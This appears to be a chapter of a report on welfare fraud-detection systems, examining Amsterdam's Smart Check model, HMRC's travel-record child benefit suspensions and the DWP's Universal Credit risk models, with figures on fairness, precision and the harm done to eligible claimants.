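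### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam did test its model extensively for discrimination before putting it into regular use. Caseworkers screened every welfare application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who found no wrongdoing in more than half of them. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of their applications.

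Smart Check used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model in which staff can see how much each characteristic adds to a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went forward for investigation.

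Amsterdam's safeguards for flagged applications were stronger than those in Rotterdam or Sweden, at least on paper. According to *Researchworthiness*, the Dutch Algorithm Register's entry for Smart Check, one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it and a third decided on the benefit. The city also wrote instructions and trained staff to guard against automation bias.

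Explaining a score does not make it more accurate, though. An applicant may learn that the city picked her because having several past addresses raised her score, but those addresses are still not evidence that her application is wrong.

The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that staff had applied the label "investigation-worthy" subjectively. More than half of the training cases had that label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people.

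### Choosing a definition of fairness

Lighthouse Reports obtained test results for the first version of the model, broken down by nationality.

| Result | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

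The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse by the fourth. The figures imply that staff considered about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones worth investigating, so the conflict in the Swedish example applied here too. The city chose to equalise the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

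To do this, it reweighted the training data. Suppose there are 100 applicants with a Western nationality and 100 with a non-Western one. Staff have labelled 40 of the Western applicants and 60 of the non-Western applicants investigation-worthy. If each of those 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups come to about 50. The other 60 Western applicants then count as 0.83 each and the other 40 non-Western applicants as 1.25, so those groups also come to about 50. The weighted data no longer contains an overall link between nationality and suspicion for the model to learn. But reweighting doesn't correct individual labels, so a wrong judgement from years ago stays in the data with a different weight.

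The first model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality. Reweighting removed nearly all of that difference but widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct. In internal tests, the new version was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that needed a closer look.

The city had also checked its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, whereas the first model had more often wrongly flagged men and people without Dutch nationality.

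### What happened in the live pilot

Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check over a few months in 2023. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better than they were at identifying applications that deserved investigation, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and it also wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

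Accounts differ on how the city compared the model with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot. If so, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' earlier work on other applications.

The extra flags probably came from the cut-off. Half the cases in the training data were worth investigating. Suppose that a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance that an application in that data was worth investigating. If the true share among real applicants was closer to 7%, the same score would mean a chance of only about 9%. Lighthouse Reports thought the city could easily have fixed this by raising the cut-off.

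The reversed bias is harder to explain, and part of it may have been chance. If the model wrongly flagged 240 people, for example, a 22% gap would mean about 132 women and 108 men. With equal numbers of men and women applying, a fair model would produce a gap at least that large in about one in eight pilots. The true number of wrong flags may have been higher or lower, but the pilot was too small to show whether the model discriminated. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, conceded that the city could not say definitely that the model did not discriminate.

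He and others wanted to go on testing, perhaps for another year, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. Groot Wassink later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consulting firm Deloitte. It had once projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

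### Can this kind of scoring be fair enough?

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had objected before the pilot began. He argued that even if reweighting made the model fair to migrants overall, it could still be unfair to migrant women, and if the city fixed that, to migrant women in certain postcodes. He also thought it illegitimate to use data about past behaviour to judge what people will do, however much the model was tested.

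Amsterdam's Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients, reached a similar conclusion. Its criticism persuaded the city to drop age and several other inputs, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment. It said that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Computer Weekly reports that Amnesty International went further in June 2026 and called for a ban on AI risk profiling in welfare, policing and migration.

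People who had worked on Smart Check or similar systems drew a different lesson from the pilot. Loek Berkers, one of its data scientists, pointed out that ending it also meant choosing to return to caseworkers, who had biases of their own. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials. On this view, the testing worked because it exposed a bad model after a few months and 1,600 applications, whereas the Swedish agency had used machine learning for more than a decade.

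De Zwart's point about ever smaller groups also applies to caseworkers, as does the conflict between definitions of fairness. Only a lottery avoids both problems, but it finds fewer errors. Whether an agency should use another method therefore depends partly on how many more errors that method finds and how investigations affect the people they clear. Smart Check failed before anyone had to weigh these factors, because it found no larger share of errors than caseworkers did and sent more people to be investigated.

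Amsterdam's experience also shows a weak point in the case for testing. The city could correct or withdraw its model once it knew about the bias, but it went back to screening by caseworkers without correcting the bias its own tests had found there against women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias in the process, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times.

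## Britain's child benefit suspensions based on travel records

In the autumn of 2025, Britain's tax authority, HMRC, stopped the child benefit of 23,794 people because travel records suggested that they had left the country. Its chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), told parliament that by July 2026 it had confirmed that about 14,400 of them were entitled to the money. HMRC was matching data to answer a factual question, whether a parent still lived in Britain, rather than calculating risk scores as Rotterdam and Sweden did.

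In a pilot the year before, HMRC staff checked each match against payroll records before stopping any payments. HMRC dropped this initial check for the rollout and restored it after parents complained. This case therefore provides a count, which the others lack, of how many eligible people a second, independent record could have protected. Most of the figures come from the investigation the National Audit Office published in June 2026.

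### Bookings with no return journey

HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, at £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further child. Parents normally have to live in the UK. After payments start, HMRC may hear nothing more from the family until the child turns 16, so it relies on parents to report that they have moved abroad. It originally estimated that it was losing between £10 million and £30 million a year to people who had left without telling it.

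In 2021 HMRC began talks with the Home Office, the interior ministry, about using travel records to find these people. The records consist mainly of details that airlines must submit before a journey, so they show only that someone intended to fly. A passenger who falls ill at the gate stays in the data. Britain does not collect border control data on people leaving the country, and its data on arrivals is not on the systems the Home Office uses to share data.

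The Home Office compared HMRC's list of claimants with its travel records and sent back the names of those who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. These records can be wrong about whether a claimant left or came back. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling': 63% of parents wrongly targeted in HMRC child benefit fraud* describes two women who never left. One stayed at home because a wedding in Norway fell through, and the other missed her flight because she was in intensive care with sepsis.

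HMRC used only flight data, so a family that flew out and took a ferry or a Channel Tunnel train home seemed never to have returned. Families in Northern Ireland had the same problem if they flew from Belfast, came back through Dublin and drove home across the land border.

Some records were wrong. Tina Pearson, a single parent in Yorkshire, lost her benefit because HMRC believed she had moved to Spain. She told The Detail that she had never been to Spain and had no passport.

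The Home Office advised HMRC that it could use the data only as a starting point for enquiries, and could not decide where someone lived from the data alone. HMRC understood this and built further checks into its pilot.

### The pilot

Between March and December 2024, HMRC tested the method on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office returned 4,262 matches, about 2% of the sample. HMRC removed 79 of them because, for example, the claimant had died, was already under investigation or was working abroad for the government.

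Experienced compliance staff then looked up the other 4,183 in the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, which holds employers' payroll records. If a claimant had been working in the UK during or after the supposed absence, HMRC left the claim alone. The check required some judgement because staff had to recognise, for example, that an occupational pension is not a job and that a company director's salary is weaker evidence of living in Britain. They cleared 527 people.

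HMRC immediately suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 people and wrote to them asking for proof that they lived in the UK. It ended the claims of those who did not reply. It found 2,245 people ineligible, 61% of those it had suspended, compared with 50% in its other child benefit checks.

The match worked very well as a way of choosing whom to check. The people it correctly identified made up about 1.1% of the sample, so checking the same number of people at random would have found about 47 of them, not 2,245. But even in the pilot, HMRC cut off 1,411 eligible families without warning. It took the match's high hit rate as support for suspending payments before checking, although nearly two in five of the suspensions had been wrong.

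### What changed before the rollout

The pilot had needed only 15 investigators, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*. For the rollout, HMRC planned to use tax credits staff who had experience of compliance checks. When they were not available in time, it used temporary staff and decided the payroll check was too complicated for them at first.

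In May 2025 a workshop of operational, analytical and policy staff moved the payroll check to the end of the enquiry, so families would lose the money before an official looked at the records to make a final decision. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Marks said the change was meant to streamline the process and that staff had wrongly judged it would make no material difference.

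The workshop also approved a longer form for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Under the Brexit withdrawal agreement, some parents can keep child benefit while living there, and HMRC needed more information to identify them. The new form had 73 questions on 14 pages, up from 14 questions on five pages in the pilot. HMRC did not test the new form, and believes that most people in the rollout received it.

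Claimants also had to supply up to four kinds of evidence: return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary from their doctor. A mother whose trip had not gone ahead had no return ticket to send. In its assessment before the rollout, HMRC had predicted only a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible people.

The pilot had covered absences in the previous 12 months, but the rollout covered the previous five years. This other important change was unplanned, and HMRC discovered it only after the rollout had begun. A parent who had spent four months abroad in 2021 and then come home could now be a match, as could a parent whose child was born after the trip.

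No single senior official was responsible for the exercise. A cross-government board that oversees data sharing considered the rollout in June and July, but HMRC did not mention the changes it was planning. HMRC regarded the payroll check as an internal matter outside the board's remit. The board told the auditors it would expect to hear about a major change between a pilot and a rollout.

HMRC opened a few hundred enquiries a week in August and more than 5,000 in one week of October.

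### How much the payroll check was worth

The National Audit Office compared the two stages by counting everyone whose match HMRC had investigated, including those the payroll check cleared. The last three rows of the table follow from its counts.

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 | 9,010 |
| Found eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 | 8,829 |
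| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 | 5,327 |
| Undecided in April 2026 | 0 | 628 |
| Precision of the travel match alone | 54% | 38% |
| Precision after the payroll check | 61% | 49% |
| Eligible people whose payments HMRC stopped | 1,411 | 14,156 |

If HMRC had done the payroll check first in the rollout, it would have suspended child benefit for 18,467 people instead of 23,794, and the other 5,327 would have kept receiving it. About 49% of those suspended would have been ineligible, instead of 38%.

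Payroll records are a good second source because they come from employers, so an error in the travel data, such as a missed flight recorded as a departure, does not affect them. But checking them cleared only 27% of the false flags in the pilot and 38% in the rollout, far below the 80% in the imaginary example at the start of this report. The main reason was probably that PAYE has no wages for parents who are self-employed or look after their children full-time. A missing payroll record was therefore weak evidence that someone had emigrated.

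It is unclear how many emigrants the check cleared by mistake, because HMRC did not investigate the people who were cleared. The version HMRC introduced late in the rollout was also simpler than the pilot's and more favourable to claimants. Some of the 5,327 may therefore have been living abroad, and experienced staff might have cleared fewer people.

Even if HMRC had kept the payroll check at the start, at least 8,829 eligible people would still have lost their payments before HMRC asked them anything. Suspending payments first therefore did more damage than moving the check. If HMRC had written to people before stopping their money, the check would mainly have saved them from filling in a form.

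Moving the check also does not explain why the precision of the travel match fell from 54% to 38%, because the auditors counted people cleared by payroll records in both totals. HMRC attributes the fall to an emergency measure it introduced during the rollout, which let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without sending documents. The auditors think this probably lowered the standard of proof. But it would account for the whole gap between 61% and 49% only if roughly 2,000 ineligible people had kept their benefit this way. The longer look-back may well have contributed too, since it could pick up people who had spent time abroad and come home.

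The match was least reliable in Northern Ireland. Marks reports that 744 of the 826 people HMRC investigated there were eligible, a precision of about 10%, compared with about 40% in the rest of the UK. Jonathan Athow, a director general at HMRC, told the Treasury Committee that the pilot had probably included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland, which might have been too few to reveal the problem. But if 90% of those people were also eligible, a breakdown by region would have shown about 126 eligible people out of 140.

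### Why the published figures differ

In December 2025 The Detail reported that 63% of the parents had been legitimate claimants. The figure came from *Child Benefit*, a written answer to parliament by Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson (2025). A month later, Marks told the committee that the share had risen to 71%.

Both figures were too high. HMRC later found that they included people it had screened but never investigated, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of a letter Marks sent in March.

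| Date of the figures | Source | Eligible | Ineligible | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2025 | Tomlinson | 14,994 (63%) | 1,019 | 7,781 |
| 30 November 2025, corrected | Marks | 10,800 (45%) | 1,000 | 12,000 |
| April 2026 | National Audit Office | 14,156 (59%) | 9,010 | 628 |
| 27 July 2026 | Marks | 14,400 (61%) | 9,300 | 100 |

The final share is close to 63% largely by coincidence, because HMRC had overcounted eligible people by about 4,200 in November and then confirmed about 3,600 more as eligible over the following months.

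The National Audit Office's press notice gives a much lower figure of "over 8000" eligible claimants. This matches the 8,829 people whom HMRC found eligible after an enquiry, without the 5,327 whom the payroll check cleared. HMRC had suspended both groups without warning, and together they numbered more than 14,000. Tomlinson (2026), in *Child Benefit*, told parliament in January that HMRC could not yet fully distinguish people cleared by payroll records from those who had supplied evidence.

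The number of people found ineligible changed even more. The Detail reported in December that HMRC had found only 4.3% of the claims fraudulent. By July, HMRC had found 39% ineligible, which includes honest mistakes as well as fraud. Eligible people had answered quickly, while enquiries about people who did not answer stayed open. When HMRC closed most of those enquiries in January and February, its count of ineligible people rose from about 1,000 to 9,600.

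Many of those findings probably rest on people's failure to reply. In January, Marks said that the people whose enquiries were still open had not responded to calls or letters and were "deemed to have left the country". The Department for Work and Pensions, by contrast, counts many such cases as inconclusive in its fraud estimates.

A claimant's failure to respond was better evidence of ineligibility in Britain than in Michigan, where many of the accused had stopped claiming months earlier. A parent who suddenly loses £44.95 a week for two children will usually notice and call. Pearson ignored HMRC's letter because she thought it was a scam, but got in touch when her money did not arrive. People who are seriously ill or rarely look at their bank account may take much longer. Between March and July the number of people classed as ineligible fell by about 300, as some people asked HMRC to reconsider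 and supplied more evidence.

The true share of ineligible people could therefore be below 39%, because some of those who did not respond were living in Britain, or above it, because some of those who telephoned were not. Nobody has measured how many people were in either group.

### What the official could have known

HMRC told the auditors that it did not use automated decisions to open enquiries, suspend payments or end claims. Its staff suspended each payment manually, following guidance. In November 2025, Marks had told the committee the same about ending claims, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025). So an official was involved every time, unlike in Michigan.

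That official had little information. The Home Office's match indicated that the claimant had been abroad for at least 12 weeks. In *Child Benefit*, Tomlinson (2025) told parliament in November that HMRC did not directly access the Home Office's passenger name records. Even with the underlying data, the official could not have known whether a passenger had boarded the plane or come home by ferry. The remaining checks could show whether the claimant was alive, still receiving the benefit or already under investigation, but not whether a family had returned from a holiday.

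HMRC's own systems held payroll records that could have contradicted the match, but managers had decided that the temporary staff should not consult them at this stage. By Jovchevski and his colleagues' definition, an official who approved a false match was therefore mistaken rather than biased.

In late October HMRC trained these officials to do a simplified payroll check, and by mid-November it had restored 5,327 people's payments. This quick repair also weakens the original reason for moving the check, since the temporary staff could evidently do a simpler version.

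Automation bias may have played some part in the decisions of the people higher up who redesigned the process. They had seen a hit rate of 61% in the pilot and removed one of the checks that had produced it. But HMRC knew that the travel data was unreliable on its own, and the evidence points more strongly to a shortage of experienced staff and the lack of anyone in charge who might have objected. HMRC also put the burden of proof on claimants by stopping their money first and then requiring them to show that they lived in Britain.

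HMRC says that child benefit law allows it to suspend payments when there is a question about eligibility, and that it had done so before in similar exercises on a small scale. With a few hundred cases, experienced staff can correct many mistakes quickly. In late October, during the rollout, HMRC had more than 20,000 enquiries open at once, and calls about them were rising to around 3,000 a week.

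### The relaunch of March 2026

HMRC stopped opening new cases at the end of October 2025. It apologised, gave people four more weeks to reply and backdated the payments it restored. Some families still waited months for their payments to be restored. Marks's figures imply that about 1,600 eligible people were still waiting for HMRC to confirm their eligibility at the end of December.

Since HMRC restarted the exercise in March 2026, staff have checked payroll records before writing to anyone. Claimants now have a month to reply before HMRC suspends their payments, and another month before it decides whether to end the claim. Claimants who don't reply can still lose the benefit, but those who reply promptly with adequate evidence no longer lose any money in the meantime.

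HMRC also improved the match. The Home Office added ferry and Channel Tunnel records. HMRC now excludes people in Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland, and cases where the child was born after the absence. Claimants need only tickets and bank statements as evidence, and have been able to submit them online since April. HMRC sends the long form only to people who may qualify under the withdrawal agreement.

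HMRC opened 50 cases a week at first, and a separate team checked how staff handled each one. By late July it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries and closed about 650, finding the claimant ineligible in almost half of the closed cases. That share is close to the 49% implied by the first rollout's figures, but it may well rise. In the first rollout, it rose from 8% in December to 41% in February because eligible people had replied first.

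### Savings, compensation and the auditors' verdict

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million. It assumed that about 9,500 claims were ineligible, or roughly £6,300 per claim. Child benefit for one child is about £1,400 a year, so the estimate appears to include several years of payments that HMRC expects it would otherwise have made. The estimate also counts people who lost their benefit because they did not reply, some of whom may have been eligible.

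After the pilot, HMRC forecast savings of £366 million over five years. With related checks, it expected a return of about £14 for every £1 spent, while the government usually looks for at least £3. Marks now expects the savings to be lower than planned. To limit the shortfall, HMRC proposes to lengthen the look-back again, this time deliberately. It says it would exclude absences that ended before the claim began and avoid investigating people twice for the same absence.

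By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about £63 each. Roughly one in 280 of the eligible people whose payments it had suspended received compensation. Compensation and complaints are poor measures of harm, though HMRC points to their low levels when asked about claimants' experience. People had to ask for compensation and show financial loss or distress, and the complaints figure covers all of HMRC's child benefit checks. HMRC could not tell the auditors how long it took on average to restore payments.

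The National Audit Office concluded that the savings were significant and that HMRC should not be deterred from trying new ways to find fraud and error. It also found that HMRC had suspended more eligible people than it needed to and made it harder for many of them to prove their case. It recommended that HMRC reassess the risks whenever it cannot get the staff it planned for, and monitor claimants' experience as well as savings.

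This verdict on the rollout is fair, but the auditors are easier on the pilot. Better management would probably have kept the payroll check at the start, but HMRC had always planned to stop payments before hearing from claimants. It ended this practice only after the public outcry in autumn 2025. The Department for Work and Pensions is now considering whether to use the same travel data to check its own claimants.

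## Universal Credit checks: reviewers who are not shown the risk score

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) deliberately does not show the risk score to staff who check requests for an advance on Universal Credit, or tell them whether a model sent them the request. The model scored some of the requests they check as low-risk. The officials who suspended child benefit, by contrast, knew that every name on their list came from a travel match.

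New claimants usually wait about five weeks for their first Universal Credit payment. If they can't manage until then, they can ask for an advance of up to the full amount of that payment and repay it from later benefit. The department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024-25, worth £0.8 billion.

### From request to review

The department used to make every new claimant attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance. Since May 2022 it has used a machine-learning model, trained on the outcomes of past requests, to help choose which new requests to check. According to DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the department usually pays a request the same day if no fraud control stops it. If the model scores a request as high-risk, an employee reviews the available information and approves or refuses the request. The National Audit Office adds that the department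 holds the money until the employee responds.

Refusing an advance does less damage than the Dutch or Michigan decisions did. The claimant can ask again, and the refusal does not automatically end their Universal Credit claim, but it can still leave them with nothing to live on for weeks.

As a control, the department also sends its reviewers a random sample of requests that the model scored as low-risk, combined "in equal proportions" with a random sample of high-risk ones. This is meant to guard against confirmation bias and to find fraud that the model missed. Staff found fraud 2.9 times as often among the model's high-risk requests as in the combined sample.

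That ratio cannot come from a half-and-half mix. Even if staff found no fraud in the low-risk half, the fraud rate in the mix would be half the rate among high-risk requests, and the ratio would be 2. So either the department weighted the results to represent all requests, or "equal proportions" means that it sampled the same fraction of each group, in which case most of the control sample would probably be low-risk requests.

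A ratio of 2.9 is not enough to calculate the model's precision either. If staff would find fraud in 10% of all requests, they would find it in 29% of the model's referrals, and the other 71% would be honest people waiting for their money. If staff would find fraud in 3% of all requests, more than nine in ten referrals would be false positives. The assessment does not give the rate for all requests or for referrals.

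### What the reviewer still knows

Hiding the score removes the most direct source of automation bias, because reviewers have no number to defer to and must judge the case from the file. The control cases help too, because any request might be one the model scored as low-risk. Dutch reviewers, by contrast, knew that every application the model sent them was supposed to be risky.

Reviewers who are not shown the score can still infer that something singled out the request in front of them, because the department pays most advances without anyone looking at them. This clue is stronger when fewer of their cases are controls. Suppose that 30% of the model's referrals are fraudulent and 5% of the low-risk controls are. If controls make up half of a reviewer's cases, 17.5% of those cases are fraudulent. If controls make up one in twenty, almost 29% are, and an experienced reviewer will expect nearly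 as much fraud as one who knows that the model chose every case. Staff also receive requests stopped by the department's other fraud checks, and those are suspect as well.

Holding the payment may also influence the reviewer. If a reviewer approves a fraudulent claim, the department loses money and can trace the decision back to them. A wrong refusal leaves the claimant without the money but may never be discovered, so a cautious reviewer who is unsure has a reason to refuse, even without a computer's advice. Claimants often have to find additional evidence, which shifts part of the burden of proof to them before the review begins.

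Hiding the risk score from reviewers cannot prevent omission errors in requests that nobody reviews, although the low-risk sample should show how common they are. Reviewers can still see who the claimant is, so a reviewer's distrust of foreign applicants can still affect the decision. Because reviewers don't know what raised the score, they cannot go straight to the doubtful fact or tell the claimant what it was.

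Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the department's February 2024 assessment did not mention automation bias. The magazine asked the department whether it had studied the problem but got no reply before publication. Hiding the score from reviewers is a sensible safeguard, but showing that it works would require comparing reviewers who see the score with reviewers who do not, and the department's fairness assessment contains no such comparison.

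Holds on advances are now short. In 2024-25, when staff approved a high-risk request, the median time from request to payment was one day, the same as for requests stopped by other fraud controls. This figure does not show how long the slowest cases took, and it excludes everyone whom staff refused.

Claimants had fared much worse under earlier checks. Stevens's *Risky business* describes people who lost their benefit for months after the department's Risk Review Team flagged them as a high fraud risk. The MP Kate Osamor had heard from 29 constituents whose payments were suspended. The BBC's *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out* reports that the department later stopped pausing claims during these checks, after complaints from claimants and politicians. It still holds back the advance during a check. Jamie Thunder of the anti-poverty charity Z2K welcomed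 the change but told the Big Issue that a suspension can be devastating whether a person or a computer causes it.

### Who gets referred

The February 2024 assessment found statistically significant differences both in how often the model referred people and in how often staff then refused them. It found these differences for every characteristic it tested, including age, disability, marital status and nationality. It did not test for differences by race or sex. The department at first withheld the assessment, then gave the Public Law Project, a legal charity, a version that redacted which groups were worse affected. The department argued that publishing those details would help fraudsters. It privately briefed members of the Public Accounts Committee, which had asked for the results.

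In July 2025 it published a fuller assessment, covering advances requested in 2024-25. In this table, a figure of 2 in the third column means the model was twice as likely to refer people in that group as people in the comparison group. The fourth column compares how often staff refused the requests after the model referred them.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood of refusal once referred | DWP's reading |
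|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | Consistent |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | Consistent |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | Inconsistent |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | Inconsistent |
| Aged 66 or over | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | Inconsistent |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | Inconsistent |
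| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | Consistent |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 | Consistent |

The startling figure for people aged 66 or over means little because few people of that age can claim Universal Credit, and they made up only 0.1% of the data.

The result for people aged 55 to 65 is much more reliable. The model referred them 2.8 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and staff were much less likely to refuse them. Delays to honest applicants therefore fell on the older group even more disproportionately than referrals did. For example, if staff refused half of the younger group's referrals, they refused 29% of the older group's, and an older applicant was about four times as likely as a younger one to have a request held up and then approved.

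The model's referrals were about as reliable for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals, since the difference between 0.97 and 1 could easily be chance. But the model referred more than twice as many requests per hundred from non-UK nationals, so they were also more than twice as likely to have an honest request held up. The same conflict between two definitions of fairness appeared in Sweden's figures.

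The department's test is hard to defend. It calls a result "good" if both figures are above 1 or both are below it. Couples pass because both of their figures are below 1, even though the model referred them only 17% less often than single people and staff refused them 76% less often once referred. If staff refused half of the single people the model referred, they refused only 12% of the couples, and the other 88% had waited for a review that did not lead to a refusal. The test also marks the nationality result as inconsistent, although one would expect an accurate model with a single cut-off to make roughly equally reliable referrals for each group.

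A deeper problem with the fourth column is that the department counts a referral as correct, and as confirmed fraud, whenever an employee refuses the payment. Some of these people may only have failed to supply a document, as many Dutch parents did. If reviewers were harder on foreign applicants than on British ones, the model would look more accurate for foreigners than it was. The National Audit Office reports that the department also feeds the outcomes of reviews back into the model, so reviewers' mistakes can affect whom it refers next. Hiding the risk score from reviewers stops it from influencing their decisions, but does not protect the data from these other sources of error.

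### Three readings of the same figures

The department concluded there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination. It argued that a person makes every decision, that the delay is short, and that the alternative would make far more honest people prove their circumstances. It also accepted that the model was not working as well as it should for older applicants and promised to retrain it to reduce the disparities by age and nationality.

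Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* states that the system discriminated against older people, disabled people and people of certain nationalities. Caroline Selman, a researcher at the charity, accused the department of a "hurt first, fix later" approach because it had introduced tools without checking for most kinds of unfairness. The later figures support the charity's claim about age and, by one measure, nationality. They suggest the opposite for disability, at least in 2024-25, when the model was far less likely to refer people who reported an illness than those who did not. The department warns that reporting an illness is not the same as being legally disabled.

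Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* calls the model "riddled with algorithmic bias" and estimates that it scores around a million requests a year. The civil liberties group wants the department to stop using any tool with unexplained disparities. A disparity does not prove discrimination, since fraud may be more common in some groups of requests, partly because thieves invent the details they submit. But the group is asking for an explanation, which outsiders cannot supply. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official transparency record from December 2025, withholds the scale of use, the model's design and almost everything about its training data.

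One outside body, the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), saw some of the confidential material. The IMA, which protects the rights of European citizens living in Britain, closed its enquiry in August 2026 without further action. Its *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) states that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. The model's results can still differ by nationality, because other facts can stand in for it, as in Amsterdam. The IMA was also assured that European citizens with rights under the Brexit agreements were at no increased risk of disadvantage, which is hard to reconcile with a referral rate 2.27 times as high for non-UK nationals as a whole.

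The model's savings are small given the attention it has attracted. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes a letter to MPs in which Peter Schofield, the department's most senior official, put the direct savings at under £5 million over three years. Staff had refused about 7,000 requests that the model had picked out, or some 2,300 a year, which is roughly one in 400 of the million requests a year that Big Brother Watch estimates. The department credits the model with helping to more than halve advances fraud, though Schofield said that other improvements had prevented much more fraud than the model had. The department cannot say what the model costs, so nobody can tell whether it pays for itself.

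### Two hundred thousand housing benefit flags

An earlier tool flagged far more claims. The Guardian reported in June 2024, using figures Big Brother Watch obtained through a freedom of information request, that the department had wrongly flagged more than 200,000 housing benefit claims over three years as being at high risk of fraud or error. About two-thirds of the flagged claims were correct, although 64% of those flagged in a pilot had been wrong. HMRC's travel match also did worse in its rollout than in its pilot, but its accuracy fell much less than the housing benefit tool's.

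Local councils pay housing benefit, and their staff reviewed the flagged claims, so the 200,000 wrong flags led to needless checks rather than false findings of fraud like Michigan's. But staff expectations can still bias the reviews. A council officer who has heard that nearly two in three flags are right will view an ambiguous bank statement with more suspicion than one who knows that two in three are wrong. An agency can easily correct that expectation by telling reviewers the hit rate from actual use and keeping it up to date.

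### Targeted Case Reviews

Most people on Universal Credit are much more likely to have a Targeted Case Review, a full check of an existing claim, than to be assessed by the advances model. DWP began these reviews in February 2022 with seven staff at one site. Its *TCR Update* (2022) shows that it first tested the process on random claims, then moved to claims selected by its risk rules. By March 2025 staff had completed 1,151,000 reviews. DWP now uses both its own reviewers and those of a contractor, TP, whose staff must pass any decision about entitlement back to civil servants.

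A review starts with a message in the claimant's online account asking for evidence, such as bank statements. She has two weeks to supply it. The reviewer reads the evidence, interviews her by telephone, and then closes the review, arranges to correct the payment, or refers suspected fraud to the counter-fraud team. The reviewer can also find that the department has been underpaying her.

The National Audit Office reports that the department expected a hit rate of 24% in 2024-25 but achieved 20%, so four out of five people went through a review when nothing was wrong with their claim. The department estimates that the reviews had saved £581 million by March 2025 and cost £358 million, a saving of about £1.60 for each £1 spent. Some of the savings from reviews already done will come in later years.

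The deadline for sending evidence is probably a greater danger to innocent claimants than automation bias. The department selects claims by simple rules or at random, and reviewers have to examine evidence and speak to the claimant. They also have time to do this, since each completed an average of 1.07 reviews a day. But if a claimant does not send the evidence within two weeks, the department can suspend their payments. It asks for evidence before stopping the money, which HMRC failed to do in 2025. Staff can also send reminders, pause a review if someone is in hospital, or telephone first if they are worried about a claimant's welfare.

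The department's performance figures measure savings, speed and errors found, which makes it harder to tell from them how well the process works for claimants. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026) is the first empirical study of the reviews and includes interviews with 22 people who had been through one. It concludes that the interviews raise significant questions about whether the department can keep the process fair as it expands. The 22 accounts can show how a review goes wrong, but not how often this happens. The wider two-year project, by the University of York's Administrative Fairness Lab and an advice charity, produced the report *Millions Reviewed: Making the DWP's 'Targeted Case Review' Process Fairer*. The Welfare Benefits Unit published it in *Targeted Case Review* in September 2026, along with a video and a guide for claimants.

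Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes the case of Jane (a pseudonym), a 64-year-old woman in Bristol. The department had known since 2018 that she had a history of suicidal thoughts. A universal credit review that began in August 2024 ended in July 2025 with a demand for nearly £2,000. She attempted suicide because of the distress it caused, and her doctor warned the department that she was at risk. An independent complaints examiner later found that the department had given her wrong advice about her service charges.

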